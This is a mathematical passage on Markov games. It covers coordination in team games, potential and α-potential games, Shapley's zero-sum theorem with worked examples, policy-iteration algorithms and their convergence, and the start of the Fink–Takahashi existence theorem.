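The reduction proves that a stationary equilibrium exists, but the joint-action MDP can be very large. With ten players and four actions each, every state has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ joint actions.

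### The coordination problem

Suppose a game has one state, and two players choose left or right at every stage. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = \tfrac12$. If both always play left, or both always play right, each earns $1/(1-\tfrac12) = 2$, and this is a stationary equilibrium. If each tosses a fair coin at every stage, they match half the time and each earns $\tfrac12/(1-\tfrac12) = 1$ in expectation. This is also a stationary equilibrium, because either action matches a fair coin toss half the time. The game therefore has a stationary equilibrium with value 1, although the optimal value of the joint-action MDP is 2.

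The gap between an equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* gives a game in which matching on one action gives both players 0, matching on the other gives both $K$, and a mismatch gives both $-P$. Although the players have no conflict of interest, matching on the first action is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone causes a mismatch. The loss relative to the optimum is $K$ per stage.

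When the joint-action MDP has several optimal joint actions, solving it does not determine which one the players should aim for. If each player solves it alone in the matching game, one may settle on left and the other on right, and they then earn nothing forever. Reacting to each other does not necessarily help. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that if two mismatched players both switch to their best replies at the same time, they swap actions, and then swap again at the next step. If a player who wants to switch does so only with some probability, the cycle eventually breaks.

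Caution can also lead players to the wrong equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* describes a one-stage game with three actions, in which the reward is 10 if both players choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. A mismatch between A and B gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. A player whose partner is still trying all three actions equally often gets an average of −3.33 from A, −4.67 from B and 1.33 from C. Two learners who both reason this way end up at C, the match with the lowest reward.

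Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) made this coordination problem a separate topic. It discusses two remedies, conventions imposed in advance and learning, and applies them state by state. Under one simple convention, the players agree on an ordering of the joint actions and always play the first optimal one. This lets them coordinate in the matching game, but the agreement has to come from outside the game.

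Without a convention, the value of a state is unclear. Suppose the two players choose actions by coin toss until they first match, then repeat that match forever. If $w$ is their expected discounted total from any stage before the first match, then $w = \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 w$, so $w = \tfrac43$. Now suppose there is an earlier state in which one player either ends the game with 0.8 for both or moves on to the matching game for no immediate reward. In the joint-action MDP, the matching game is worth 2, so moving on is worth 1 and looks better than stopping. For players who have not yet coordinated, moving on is worth only $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac43 = \tfrac23$, so they should stop.

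In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier deals with this by adding the coordination mechanism's current status to the state and running value iteration on the larger game. In the example, the state would record whether the players have matched yet and, if so, on which action. The rule "toss until you match, then repeat" is stationary in that larger game.

The contraction property also depends on the choice of equilibrium. The joint-action Bellman operator, which always takes the best outcome of the one-shot game, is a contraction. In *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022) note that, for games with identical rewards, an operator that returns the value of some equilibrium of the one-shot game need not be a contraction. For example, suppose a rule for the matching game selects a pure matching equilibrium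 when the continuation value is below 1.5 and the coin-tossing equilibrium otherwise. Inputs just below and just above 1.5 then give outputs almost ½ apart.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* uses such cases to separate three kinds of claim: that two models are the same object under different names, that a theorem converts one into the other while preserving values and solutions, and that the two merely look alike. The monograph counts the joint-action MDP as an exact reduction for a planner who issues joint actions, but only as an analogy for players who choose separately, because they may be unable to reach the optimal value even though it is the same.

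### Dropping a premise

**Unequal discount factors.** Players with identical rewards do not have the same objective if their discount factors differ. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails once. If the choices match, both get 1 immediately. If they differ, both get 3 one stage later. The game then ends. A mismatch is worth 1.5 to a player with discount factor ½, who prefers it to a match, but only 0.75 to a player with discount factor ¼, who prefers a match.

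The players always receive identical rewards, yet they are playing matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. The game has no deterministic equilibrium, and in its only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds. Existence therefore has to come from the theorem for finite games with any payoffs. The proof for teams fails because the two players' discounted totals now differ, so a deviation can raise one while lowering the other.

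If players see different things, the single agent can use information that no individual player has. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* illustrates this with two rescuers looking for a victim who is behind the left or right door with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and each must enter a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other one, and they incur a penalty if they split up.

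A planner who sees both signals sends both rescuers to the likelier door and expects $0.64 \cdot 10 - 0.04 \cdot 10 = 6$, since conflicting signals are worth 0 on average. If each rescuer follows its own signal, they split up 32% of the time, so they expect 5.36 when the penalty for splitting up is 2 and −0.4 when it is 20. With the larger penalty, they do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which is worth 0 on average.

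An optimum is still an equilibrium. If a pair of rules is the best among those the rescuers can follow, no rescuer can gain by changing only its own rule, because the rescuers could also have followed the changed pair. In a longer game, however, each player's rule generally has to depend on everything it has observed, and the equilibrium need not be stationary. One can still construct a one-player problem, but its state is a probability distribution over the true state and all the players' private histories. The monograph classes this conversion as exact too, though it requires full knowledge of the model and solving the resulting problem takes far more computation.

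When players have different rewards, maximising the sum of those rewards need not give a stationary equilibrium. Take the two firms in a market that never slumps. The sum of their rewards per stage is 8 if both hold their prices, 5 if one cuts and 4 if both cut, so the joint optimum is for both always to hold. But this market is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so always holding is not a stationary equilibrium. If one firm cuts while the other holds, it gains 1 per stage while the sum falls by 3. This deviation is a worse policy in the one-player problem, but the firm still prefers it because it maximises only its own reward.

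If each firm received the sum of all firms' rewards, holding would be the unique stationary equilibrium, but the game would be different. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* argues that designers who train learning systems on summed rewards should report the summing as a change to the problem.

The proof works even without identical rewards, as long as a single joint policy gives every player, from every state, the most that player could get from any joint policy. Yongacoglu and colleagues call such a policy team optimal. They define common interest games as those where a team optimal policy exists and every other deterministic joint policy gives every player a lower sum of values over all states.

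The market with slumps is an example. When continuation values are those from always holding, a firm's one-shot payoff is highest if both firms hold, so even a firm that could dictate its rival's price would have both hold. The firms' rewards differ whenever one of them cuts alone, but the firms agree on the best joint policy. As in the matching game, this agreement does not rule out worse equilibria, and both firms always cutting is still one.

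### Markov potential games

Games with a potential function keep much of the simplicity of team games, even when the players want different outcomes. Monderer and Shapley introduced the idea for one-shot games in 1996, and *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends it to games with states.

Write $v_i(s;x)$ for player $i$'s value from state $s$ under the stationary profile $x$. The game is a Markov potential game if there is one function $\Phi(s;x)$, the same for all players, such that

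$$\Phi(s;x_i',x_{-i}) - \Phi(s;x_i,x_{-i}) = v_i(s;x_i',x_{-i}) - v_i(s;x_i,x_{-i})$$

for every player $i$, every state $s$, all stationary strategies $x_i$ and $x_i'$, and all stationary strategies $x_{-i}$ of the others. Whoever deviates, $\Phi$ changes by exactly what the deviator gains. Equivalently, $v_i(s;x) = \Phi(s;x) + U_i(s;x_{-i})$, where $U_i$ is a part of the player's payoff that its own strategy cannot influence. In a team, the common value function is itself a potential.

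*Every finite Markov potential game has a stationary equilibrium in which nobody randomises.*

Let $\bar\Phi(x)$ be the sum of $\Phi(s;x)$ over all states. There are finitely many deterministic stationary profiles, so one of them, $x$, maximizes $\bar\Phi$ among them. Fix a player $i$. With the others' strategies held constant, player $i$ faces an MDP, which has a deterministic stationary policy $x_i'$ that is optimal from every state. Switching to $x_i'$ cannot raise $\bar\Phi$, so it cannot raise the sum of player $i$'s values over the states. Since $x_i'$ is optimal, switching to it also cannot lower player $i$'s value at any state. The values are therefore equal at every state, so $x_i$ was already optimal from every state.

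Leonardos and colleagues give a longer argument. They start from a profile that maximises the potential over all profiles, including randomised ones, and replace each player's strategy in turn with a deterministic best reply. Each replacement keeps the potential at its maximum.

Summing over states matters because a profile that maximises the potential from only one starting state may prescribe anything at states that play never reaches, and so may contain empty threats. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the result as saying that a maximiser of the potential is a Nash equilibrium. In the sense of equilibrium used here, this holds only if the profile maximises the potential from every state. An equilibrium need not maximise the potential. In the matching game, tossing coins is an equilibrium with potential 1, while the maximum is 2.

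A potential also helps players who learn separately. The gradient of each player's value with respect to their own strategy equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that strategy, so when all players follow their own gradients at the same time, they jointly perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Which equilibrium they approach depends on where they start.

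### Why a potential at every stage is not enough

If the rewards in each state form a potential game and the players cannot influence the transitions, the whole game has a potential. Suppose player $i$'s reward is $\phi(s,a) + u_i(s,a_{-i})$, where $\phi$ is common to all players and $u_i$ does not depend on player $i$'s own action. The discounted total of the $\phi$ terms is then a potential for the whole game, because player $i$ can affect neither which states occur nor the value of $u_i$ in them.

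If actions affect the transitions, a player can steer towards states where $u_i$ is high, and the argument fails. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two players, A and B, and two states. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives nothing, whatever they do, and in state 1 the rewards are swapped. Since the rewards in each state are constant, each state on its own is a potential game. But both players choose 0 or 1 at every stage, and the state changes exactly when their choices differ. In state 0, A wants to match and B wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies again. Whatever deterministic rules the two adopt, one of them can do better by switching, so by the theorem above the game has no potential.

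This example also contradicts the end of the discussion of potential games in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, which treats it as sufficient that each player's reward is a shared term plus a term that depends only on the state and the player's own action. The example satisfies this condition with a shared term of zero. The condition does suffice if transitions do not depend on actions.

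Opposed preferences over states are not the only obstacle. The firms in the slump market agree on the best joint policy, and each state is a potential game: in a healthy market, let $\phi$ be 0 if both hold, 1 if one cuts and 3 if both cut. Yet the whole game has no potential. To see this, start in a healthy market with both firms always cutting, and change one firm's strategy at a time until both are back where they began:

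| Change of strategy | That firm's value before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 switches to always holding | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Firm 2 switches to holding half the time | 6.8 | 7.25 | 0.45 |
| Firm 1 returns to always cutting | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Firm 2 returns to always cutting | 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

If a potential existed, it would change by each of these gains in turn and then return to its original value, so the gains would add up to 0. They add up to 0.75, so no potential exists.

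Conversely, a game can have a potential even if one of its states does not. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, two players compete in one state for a fixed total reward. In the next state, each receives what the other won, scaled up to offset the discounting. Both players earn the same amount over the two stages, so their interests don't conflict.

### Approximate potentials

Exact potentials are rare when actions affect transitions, so *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows an error. The worst error of a function $\Psi(s;x)$ is the largest difference, over all players, states and deviations, between a player's gain from deviating and the change in $\Psi$. The smallest worst error over a suitable class of bounded, uniformly continuous functions is $\alpha$. Guo and colleagues prove that some function in the class attains this minimum, and they call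 that function an α-potential. A Markov potential game has $\alpha = 0$. In the slump market, the four errors around the loop add up to 0.75 for any $\Psi$, so at least one of them is 0.1875 or more, and $\alpha$ is at least 0.1875.

If a profile comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum of an α-potential from every state, no player can gain more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$ by deviating. A deviation raises the α-potential by at most $\varepsilon$, and the player's gain exceeds that rise by at most $\alpha$. Such a profile may not exist, because an α-potential can have different maximisers from different starting states.

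Every finite Markov game has some $\alpha$, since $\Psi = 0$ gives a finite error. The framework is therefore informative only when $\alpha$ is small compared with the players' values, and it cannot be used to prove that an exact equilibrium exists when $\alpha$ is positive.

Guo and colleagues show that $\alpha$ is small in two kinds of game. In congestion games, where many small players share resources, their bound on $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of players. In games that are almost team games, the bound grows linearly with how far individual rewards depart from the common reward.

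The joint-action MDP gives a rough version of the bound for near-teams. If every player's reward differs from a common reward $r$ by at most $\kappa$, then under any joint policy each player's value differs from the value under $r$ by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. A joint policy that is optimal for $r$ maximises the value under $r$ from every state, so a player who deviates from it gains at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.2, while a constant reward of 1 has a discounted value of 10.

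## Two players with opposed interests: Shapley's theorem of 1953

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single planner cannot choose a joint policy that suits both, as it could in the team game. When the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, player 2 pays player 1 the amount $r(s,a,b)$. Player 1 wants to maximise the expected discounted total of these payments, and player 2 wants to minimise it. Shapley proved in 1953 that player 1 has a stationary strategy that guarantees an expected total of at least some number, called the value of the game, and that player 2 has one that keeps the expected total at or below the same number.

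As with identical rewards in a team, opposed rewards give the players opposed interests only if they share a discount factor. Otherwise a delayed payment can raise player 1's discounted payoff by more than it lowers player 2's.

### Shapley's stopping game

Shapley's model has no discounting. After every stage the game ends with a probability that may depend on the state and the actions but is always at least some fixed $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. Let $p(s' \mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that play continues in state $s'$, so these probabilities sum over $s'$ to at most $1-\sigma$. If no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the expected total reward is at most $M + (1-\sigma)M + (1-\sigma)^2M + \dots = M/\sigma$. Kalogiannis (2021) sets this out in Shapley's notation in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*.

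A constant stopping probability is plainly the same as a constant discount factor. For a varying one, Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, lets the discount factor vary with the state and the actions too. One can also keep it constant. Put $\gamma = 1-\sigma$, add a state called "over" where the reward is 0 for ever, and define

$$P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a,b)}{\gamma}, \qquad P(\text{over} \mid s,a,b) = 1 - \sum_{s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s,a,b)}{\gamma}.$$

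These are probabilities because the $p$'s sum to at most $\gamma$. In the discounted game, each step between live states contributes a factor $\gamma P$, which equals $p$. The discounted weight of any path is therefore the probability that the stopping game follows it, so every pair of strategies gives the same expected total in both games.

### The minimax theorem and the Shapley operator

Shapley built on von Neumann's minimax theorem for games with a single stage. Let $C$ be a matrix whose entry $C(a,b)$ is what player 2 pays player 1, and let the players randomise with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Then

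$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,C(a,b)\,y(b) = \min_y \max_x \sum_{a,b} x(a)\,C(a,b)\,y(b).$$

The common number is the value of the matrix, $\operatorname{val} C$. Player 1 has an optimal mixture that guarantees an expected payoff of at least $\operatorname{val} C$ against every column, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's expected payoff to at most $\operatorname{val} C$ against every row.

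Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, quote a more general version for continuous payoffs that are concave in player 1's strategy and convex in player 2's. It doesn't apply directly to stationary strategies, because a player's discounted total may not be concave in that player's own stationary probabilities, as the price-setting firms example showed. It does apply to mixtures over complete history-dependent plans, but the optimal plans it gives may require memory.

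Shapley applied the theorem one state at a time instead. The Shapley operator turns a list of values $v$ into the values of the one-shot games that $v$ defines:

$$(Tv)(s) = \operatorname{val}\Bigl( r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s') \Bigr)_{a,b}.$$

To show that it is a contraction, one needs a fact about matrices.

*If no entry of $B$ differs from the matching entry of $C$ by more than $d$, then $|\operatorname{val} B - \operatorname{val} C| \le d$.*

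Suppose player 1 plays the game $C$ with a mixed strategy that is optimal for $B$. Against every column, this strategy yields at least $\operatorname{val} B$ in $B$, and so at least $\operatorname{val} B - d$ in $C$. Hence $\operatorname{val} C \ge \operatorname{val} B - d$, and swapping the two matrices gives $\operatorname{val} B \ge \operatorname{val} C - d$.

At each state, the matrices that define $Tv$ and $Tw$ have the same rewards, so their entries differ only by $\gamma$ times an average of $v - w$, which is at most $\gamma\|v-w\|$ in size. Therefore $\|Tv - Tw\| \le \gamma\|v-w\|$. By Banach's theorem, $T$ has exactly one fixed point $v^*$, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting values.

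Sorin derives the same bound from two properties of $T$, without using the matrix entries. Raising $v$ never lowers $Tv$, and adding a constant $c$ to $v$ at every state adds $\gamma c$ to $Tv$ at every state. Since $v$ is at most $w + \|v-w\|$ at every state, $Tv$ is at most $Tw + \gamma\|v-w\|$. This argument also works when the players have infinitely many actions, as long as each one-shot game has a value.

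### The fixed point is the value of the game

*Let $v^*$ be the fixed point of the Shapley operator. At each state $s$, let $x^*(s)$ and $y^*(s)$ be optimal in the one-shot game that $v^*$ defines there. From every starting state $s_0$, player 1 earns at least $v^*(s_0)$ by always playing $x^*$, and player 2 concedes at most $v^*(s_0)$ by always playing $y^*$, whatever strategy the opponent uses.*

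For the proof, suppose play stops after $n$ stages in state $s_n$, and player 2 then pays player 1 $v^*(s_n)$, discounted by $\gamma^n$. Suppose also that player 1 follows $x^*$, while player 2 uses any strategy, including one that depends on the history of play. At the last stage, whatever the history, player 1 faces the one-shot game at the current state $s$, where $x^*(s)$ guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v^*(s)$. At the stage before, the rest of the game is therefore worth at least $v^*$ of the next state, so the same argument applies. Repeating it back to the first stage shows that player 1's expected payoff is at least $v^*(s_0)$.

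The real game has no closing payment, and its rewards continue after stage $n$. Each of these differences changes the total by at most $\gamma^n M/(1-\gamma)$, so player 1 earns at least

$$v^*(s_0) - \frac{2\gamma^n M}{1-\gamma}.$$

This holds for every $n$, so player 1 earns at least $v^*(s_0)$. The same argument with the roles reversed covers player 2.

The pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is therefore a stationary equilibrium. By the theorem, $x^*$ also guarantees player 1 at least the value of the game, even against an opponent who departs from $y^*$ and reacts to the past. This is more than the fact that the opponent of a stationary player has a best reply that ignores the past.

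A stationary strategy secures $v^*$ from every state only if its mixture at each state is optimal in the one-shot game there. Suppose player 1's mixture at some state $s$ is not optimal. Then player 2 has an action that brings the one-shot payoff below $v^*(s)$. By playing that action once and $y^*$ from then on, player 2 keeps the total discounted payoff from $s$ below $v^*(s)$.

The fact about matrices also bounds the effect of errors in the model. If every estimated reward is within $\delta$ of the true one, the values of the estimated and true games differ by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$.

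### An irrational value

Take a game with one live state and $\gamma = \tfrac12$. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | pays 1, play continues | pays 0, play ends |
| Bottom | pays 0, play ends | pays 1, play ends |

In Shapley's form, the game stops with probability ½ after (Top, Left) and with certainty after anything else. If the live state is worth $v$, the one-shot game has $1 + v/2$ and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A two-by-two game with positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has value $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, so

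$$v = \frac{1 + v/2}{2 + v/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v^2 + 3v - 2 = 0.$$

The positive solution is $v^* = (\sqrt{17}-3)/2$, about 0.5616. Both players choose their first action with probability $1 - v^*$, about 0.438, which is also irrational. Starting from 0, the updates give 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610. The error shrinks about tenfold each time, although the theorem guarantees only a halving. This is because play continues only if the players choose Top and Left together, which happens with probability $0.438^2 \approx 0.19$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 0.096, the factor by which each update shrinks the error near $v^*$.

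So a game with rational rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor can have an irrational value, which no finite sequence of arithmetic operations on those inputs can compute exactly. An MDP with rational inputs always has rational values, because it has a deterministic optimal policy, whose values solve linear equations with rational coefficients. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* lists classes of zero-sum games that share this property, including games in which a single player controls all the transitions.

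To see why that helps, write down what it means for player 1's mixture $x$ to secure $v$ at state $s$. For every action $b$ of player 2,

$$\sum_a x(a \mid s)\Bigl( r(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,v(s') \Bigr) \ge v(s).$$

The inequalities contain products of the unknowns $x$ and $v$. If the transitions depend only on $b$, these products disappear because the probabilities $x$ sum to 1. The inequalities are then linear, and maximising the sum of the values subject to them is a linear program, which has a rational solution.

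Raghavan gives an example with two states, in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. In the first state, the payoffs against Left and Right are 3 and 4 for Top, and 7 and 0 for Bottom. In the second, they are 4 and 1 for Top, and 0 and 5 for Bottom. Left always leads to the first state and Right to the second. At $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the states have values 6.5 and 5.5. Player 2 plays Left and Right with equal probability in both states, and player 1 plays Top with probability 15/16 in the first state and 9/16 in the second.

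Attia and Oliu-Barton found a way to get the value from one state out of a single large matrix game. Its rows and columns are the players' deterministic stationary strategies. For any pair of these, Cramer's rule for linear equations writes the discounted total as a quotient $N/D$ with $D$ positive. The quotient is not linear in a player's probabilities at a state, but $N$ and $D$ are, which lets the minimax theorem back in. The value of the Markov game is the one number $z$ for which the matrix with entries $N - zD$ has value 0. In the example, after division by a common factor, that matrix is

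$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - z/2 & -z \\ -z & 1-z \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its value is 0 when $(1-z/2)(1-z) = z^2$, which is again $z^2+3z-2=0$.

### Equal values and interchangeable strategies

The price-setting firms had three stationary equilibria with different values. That can't happen in a zero-sum game. Write $u(x,y)$ for player 1's total from some starting state, and let $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ both be equilibria from that state, with or without memory. Since $x$ is a best reply to $y$, and $y'$ is a best reply to $x'$,

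$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y').$$

Exchanging the two equilibria gives $u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$. All four numbers are therefore equal, and every equilibrium is worth $v^*$.

The pairs $(x',y)$ and $(x,y')$ are also equilibria. Player 1 can earn no more than $u(x,y)$ against $y$, and $x'$ earns that much. Player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $u(x',y')$ against $x'$, and $y$ holds player 1 to that amount. So neither player gains by deviating from $(x',y)$. The same argument with the two original equilibria exchanged shows that $(x,y')$ is an equilibrium.

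This removes the coordination problem that teams face. If opponents each compute an optimal strategy independently, their strategies always form an equilibrium, even if they have different equilibria in mind. Restricting them to stationary strategies also leaves the set of equilibrium payoffs unchanged, because two opposed players, unlike the firms that gained from tit-for-tat, have no outcome that is better for both.

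### Perfect information

A Markov game has perfect information if at most one player has more than one action in each state, as in chess or backgammon. The one-shot game at each state then reduces to choosing the largest or smallest entry in a list, so neither player needs to randomise. By Shapley's theorem, both players therefore have optimal strategies that are stationary and deterministic. If the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are rational, the values are rational too, because they solve the linear equations for that pair of strategies.

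Randomisation therefore matters only because the players move simultaneously. Suppose that in the example player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing, with no discounting between the two moves. Player 2 can always answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so the game is worth 0. If player 1 sees player 2's move instead, player 1 always earns at least 1. Player 2 then does best to choose Right and end the game, so the game is worth 1. The value with simultaneous moves, 0.5616, lies between the two.

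### Larger state spaces and other kinds of discounting

The contraction argument assumes very little about the set of states. Sorin lists what it needs in general: a complete set of bounded functions on the states such that every one-shot game defined by a function in the set has a value, these values form a function that is also in the set, and the players have measurable strategies that are nearly optimal at every state. Without measurability, the expected payoff may not be well defined. With finitely many states, only the existence of a value for each one-shot game needs a substantial proof.

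Vrieze lists early results of this kind. Kushner and Chamberlain allowed compact action sets in 1969. A year later Maitra and Parthasarathy also allowed a compact metric state space, with continuity conditions on the rewards and transitions. Zero-sum games are easier to handle here because each one-shot game has exactly one value, so there is no need to choose among several equilibrium payoffs at each of uncountably many states.

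When rewards are unbounded, the proof needs a different way to measure distance. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, study games with countably many states where the cost of serving a population, for instance, can grow without limit. They pick a function $V_0 \ge 1$ that bounds the rewards up to a constant, and measure the difference between two value functions relative to $V_0$. If $V_0$ grows by a factor of at most $m$ per stage on average, and no discount factor exceeds $\bar\alpha$, each update multiplies this distance by at most $\bar\alpha m$. The proof therefore needs $\bar\alpha m < 1$. With $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, this holds if $V_0$ grows by 5% per stage, since the product is 0.945, but not if it grows by 12%, since the product is 1.008.

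In their model, either player may also end the game, for a payment of $g_1(s)$ if player 1 stops and $g_2(s)$ if player 2 does. The new operator lowers the value of continuing to $g_2(s)$ if player 2 would rather stop, then raises it to $g_1(s)$ if player 1 would rather stop. Limiting two numbers to the same range never moves them further apart, so the operator is still a contraction, and the game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies and stopping rules.

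Without discounting, stationary strategies may not be enough, even in finite games. Mertens and Neyman proved in the early 1980s that a finite zero-sum game with long-run average rewards has a value. This value is the limit of the discounted values, normalized to the scale of a single reward, as the discount factor approaches 1. But Vrieze describes Blackwell and Ferguson's "big match", in which one player has no optimal strategy and must use the history of play in a complicated way to come close to the value.

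### Policy iteration

Shapley's updates also give an algorithm, but it slows down as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In an MDP, policy iteration is usually faster. It computes the exact value function of the current policy, switches to a policy that is greedy for it, and repeats. The values never get worse, so with finitely many deterministic policies the method must end. To extend it to two players, one must decide which strategies to hold fixed during the evaluation.

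*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) gives a convergent algorithm for games that never end. Raghavan describes the discounted version, which he credits to Hoffman and Karp. In each iteration, this version solves the one-shot games only to find player 2's optimal mixtures. It then holds these fixed, solves the MDP that player 1 faces, and uses the resulting values in the next iteration.

After its first round, the method converges at least as fast as Shapley's updates. Let $w$ be the value of player 1's best reply to player 2's current strategy $y$. Then $w \ge v^*$, because player 2 has no strategy that holds player 1 below $v^*$. In the one-shot games that $w$ defines, player 2 can limit player 1 to $w$ by playing $y$, so an optimal strategy $y'$ does at least as well, and $Tw \le w$. In the MDP that player 1 faces against $y'$, one update takes $w$ to $Tw$, and further updates never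 raise the values. They converge to the next round's values $w'$, so $v^* \le w' \le Tw$.

Solving an MDP in every round is expensive. In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed holding both players' mixtures fixed, which leaves only a system of linear equations to solve. Their method amounts to Newton's method for the equation $Tv - v = 0$. Here is how the three algorithms do on the game worth $(\sqrt{17}-3)/2 \approx 0.5615528$, starting from 0:

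| Round | Shapley's updates | Hoffman–Karp | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6666667 | 0.5714286 |
| 2 | 0.5555556 | 0.5714286 | 0.5615551 |
| 3 | 0.5609756 | 0.5625 | 0.5615528 |

Raghavan reports that Breton also found the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method the fastest, whenever it converged, in tests on random games with 15 states and 15 actions. But the method can cycle for ever, as Van der Wal showed in 1978. When both players change strategy at once, the new values may be higher or lower than the old ones, so the players may return to an earlier pair of strategies.

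In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to repair it by shortening each step from the current values towards the new ones until it reduced the sum of the squares of $Tv - v$ over the states. They published a proof that the modified algorithm always converges to $v^*$, but Badger and colleagues found a gap in the proof and a three-state game on which the algorithm never finishes.

In their game only player 2 has a choice, and $\gamma = 0.6$. From state $A$ player 2 moves to $B$ or $C$, and the reward is $-\sqrt2/2$ either way. After that, the reward at every step is $-\tfrac12$ in $B$ and $\tfrac12$ in $C$, so player 2, who minimises, should move to $B$. If all estimates start at 0, the two moves tie and the algorithm may select $C$. Evaluating that strategy gives about 0.04 for $A$, −1.25 for $B$ and 1.25 for $C$.

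The sum of squares is 1 at the start. After a fraction $t$ of the step towards these values, it is about $1 + 0.12t + 1.13t^2$, which is larger than 1 however small $t$ is, so the algorithm keeps shortening the step and never accepts one. Player 2's best move switches to $B$ as soon as the estimate for $B$ falls below the estimate for $C$. The sum of squares therefore has a kink at the starting point, and the slope that Filar and Tolwinski's proof relies on does not exist there.

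Badger and colleagues' algorithm, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, keeps the fast evaluation but checks its result. If the new values do not shrink the largest absolute entry of $Tv - v$ to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, the algorithm either improves them with Shapley updates or discards them and applies one Shapley update to the old values. Every round therefore shrinks this entry by at least the factor $\gamma$, up to the error in solving the one-shot games, so the algorithm cannot cycle.

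In their tests on games with 200 to 1,000 states, the median running time was 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for Shapley's updates. On large inventory problems where an adversary perturbs the transition probabilities, the median was about 85 seconds, compared with more than six hours. The Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method had similar median times but got stuck in a cycle on some of the inventory problems. It is still unknown whether Filar and Tolwinski's approach can be made to converge while remaining a form of Newton's method.

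## Finite games with any payoffs: the Fink–Takahashi theorem

For team games and two-player zero-sum games, the existence proofs first find the values as the fixed point of a contraction, then derive the strategies from them. This approach fails for general payoffs because a one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. In 1964, Fink and Takahashi solved this problem by making the strategies part of the fixed point.

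*Every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium.*

### Why a contraction on values is not available

A Bellman operator has to return a single number, but the price-setting game can have several equilibrium payoffs. Suppose a healthy market is worth 8 and a slump 4. The one-shot game in a healthy market then has three equilibria: both firms hold and get 8 each, both cut and get 4 each, or each holds with probability 2/3 and expects 6.

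An operator that always selects the equilibrium with the highest payoff is not a contraction, because its output can jump. If a slump is worth 4 and the value of a healthy market falls from just above 6 to just below it, holding stops being an equilibrium and the output drops from 7 to 4. Kakutani's theorem, the usual tool for set-valued maps, doesn't apply to an operator that returns all three payoffs, because it requires convex sets and {4, 6, 8} is not convex.

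For the two firms, a rule that always selects the outcome in which both cut does work, because that outcome is an equilibrium of the one-shot game whatever the continuation values, and the resulting operator is a contraction. But in some games every selection rule is discontinuous, and Greenwald and colleagues constructed a very small example.

### The keep/send game

The game has two players and two states, and only one player has a choice in each state. The discount factor is ¾.

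| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Player 1 gets 1, Player 2 gets 0, play stays in state 1 | Player 1 gets 0, Player 2 gets 3, play moves to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets 3, Player 2 gets 1, play stays in state 2 | both get 0, play moves to state 1 |

Player 1 would like play to be in state 2 with Player 2 keeping, and Player 2 would like Player 1 to send as often as possible. There are four deterministic stationary profiles, and in each of them someone gains by switching:

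| Player 1, Player 2 | Values in state 1 | Values in state 2 | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep, keep | 4 and 0 | 12 and 4 | Player 1 sends, and gets 9 instead of 4 in state 1 |
| send, keep | 9 and 6 | 12 and 4 | Player 2 sends, and gets 5.14 instead of 4 in state 2 |
| send, send | 0 and 6.86 | 0 and 5.14 | Player 1 keeps, and gets 4 instead of 0 in state 1 |
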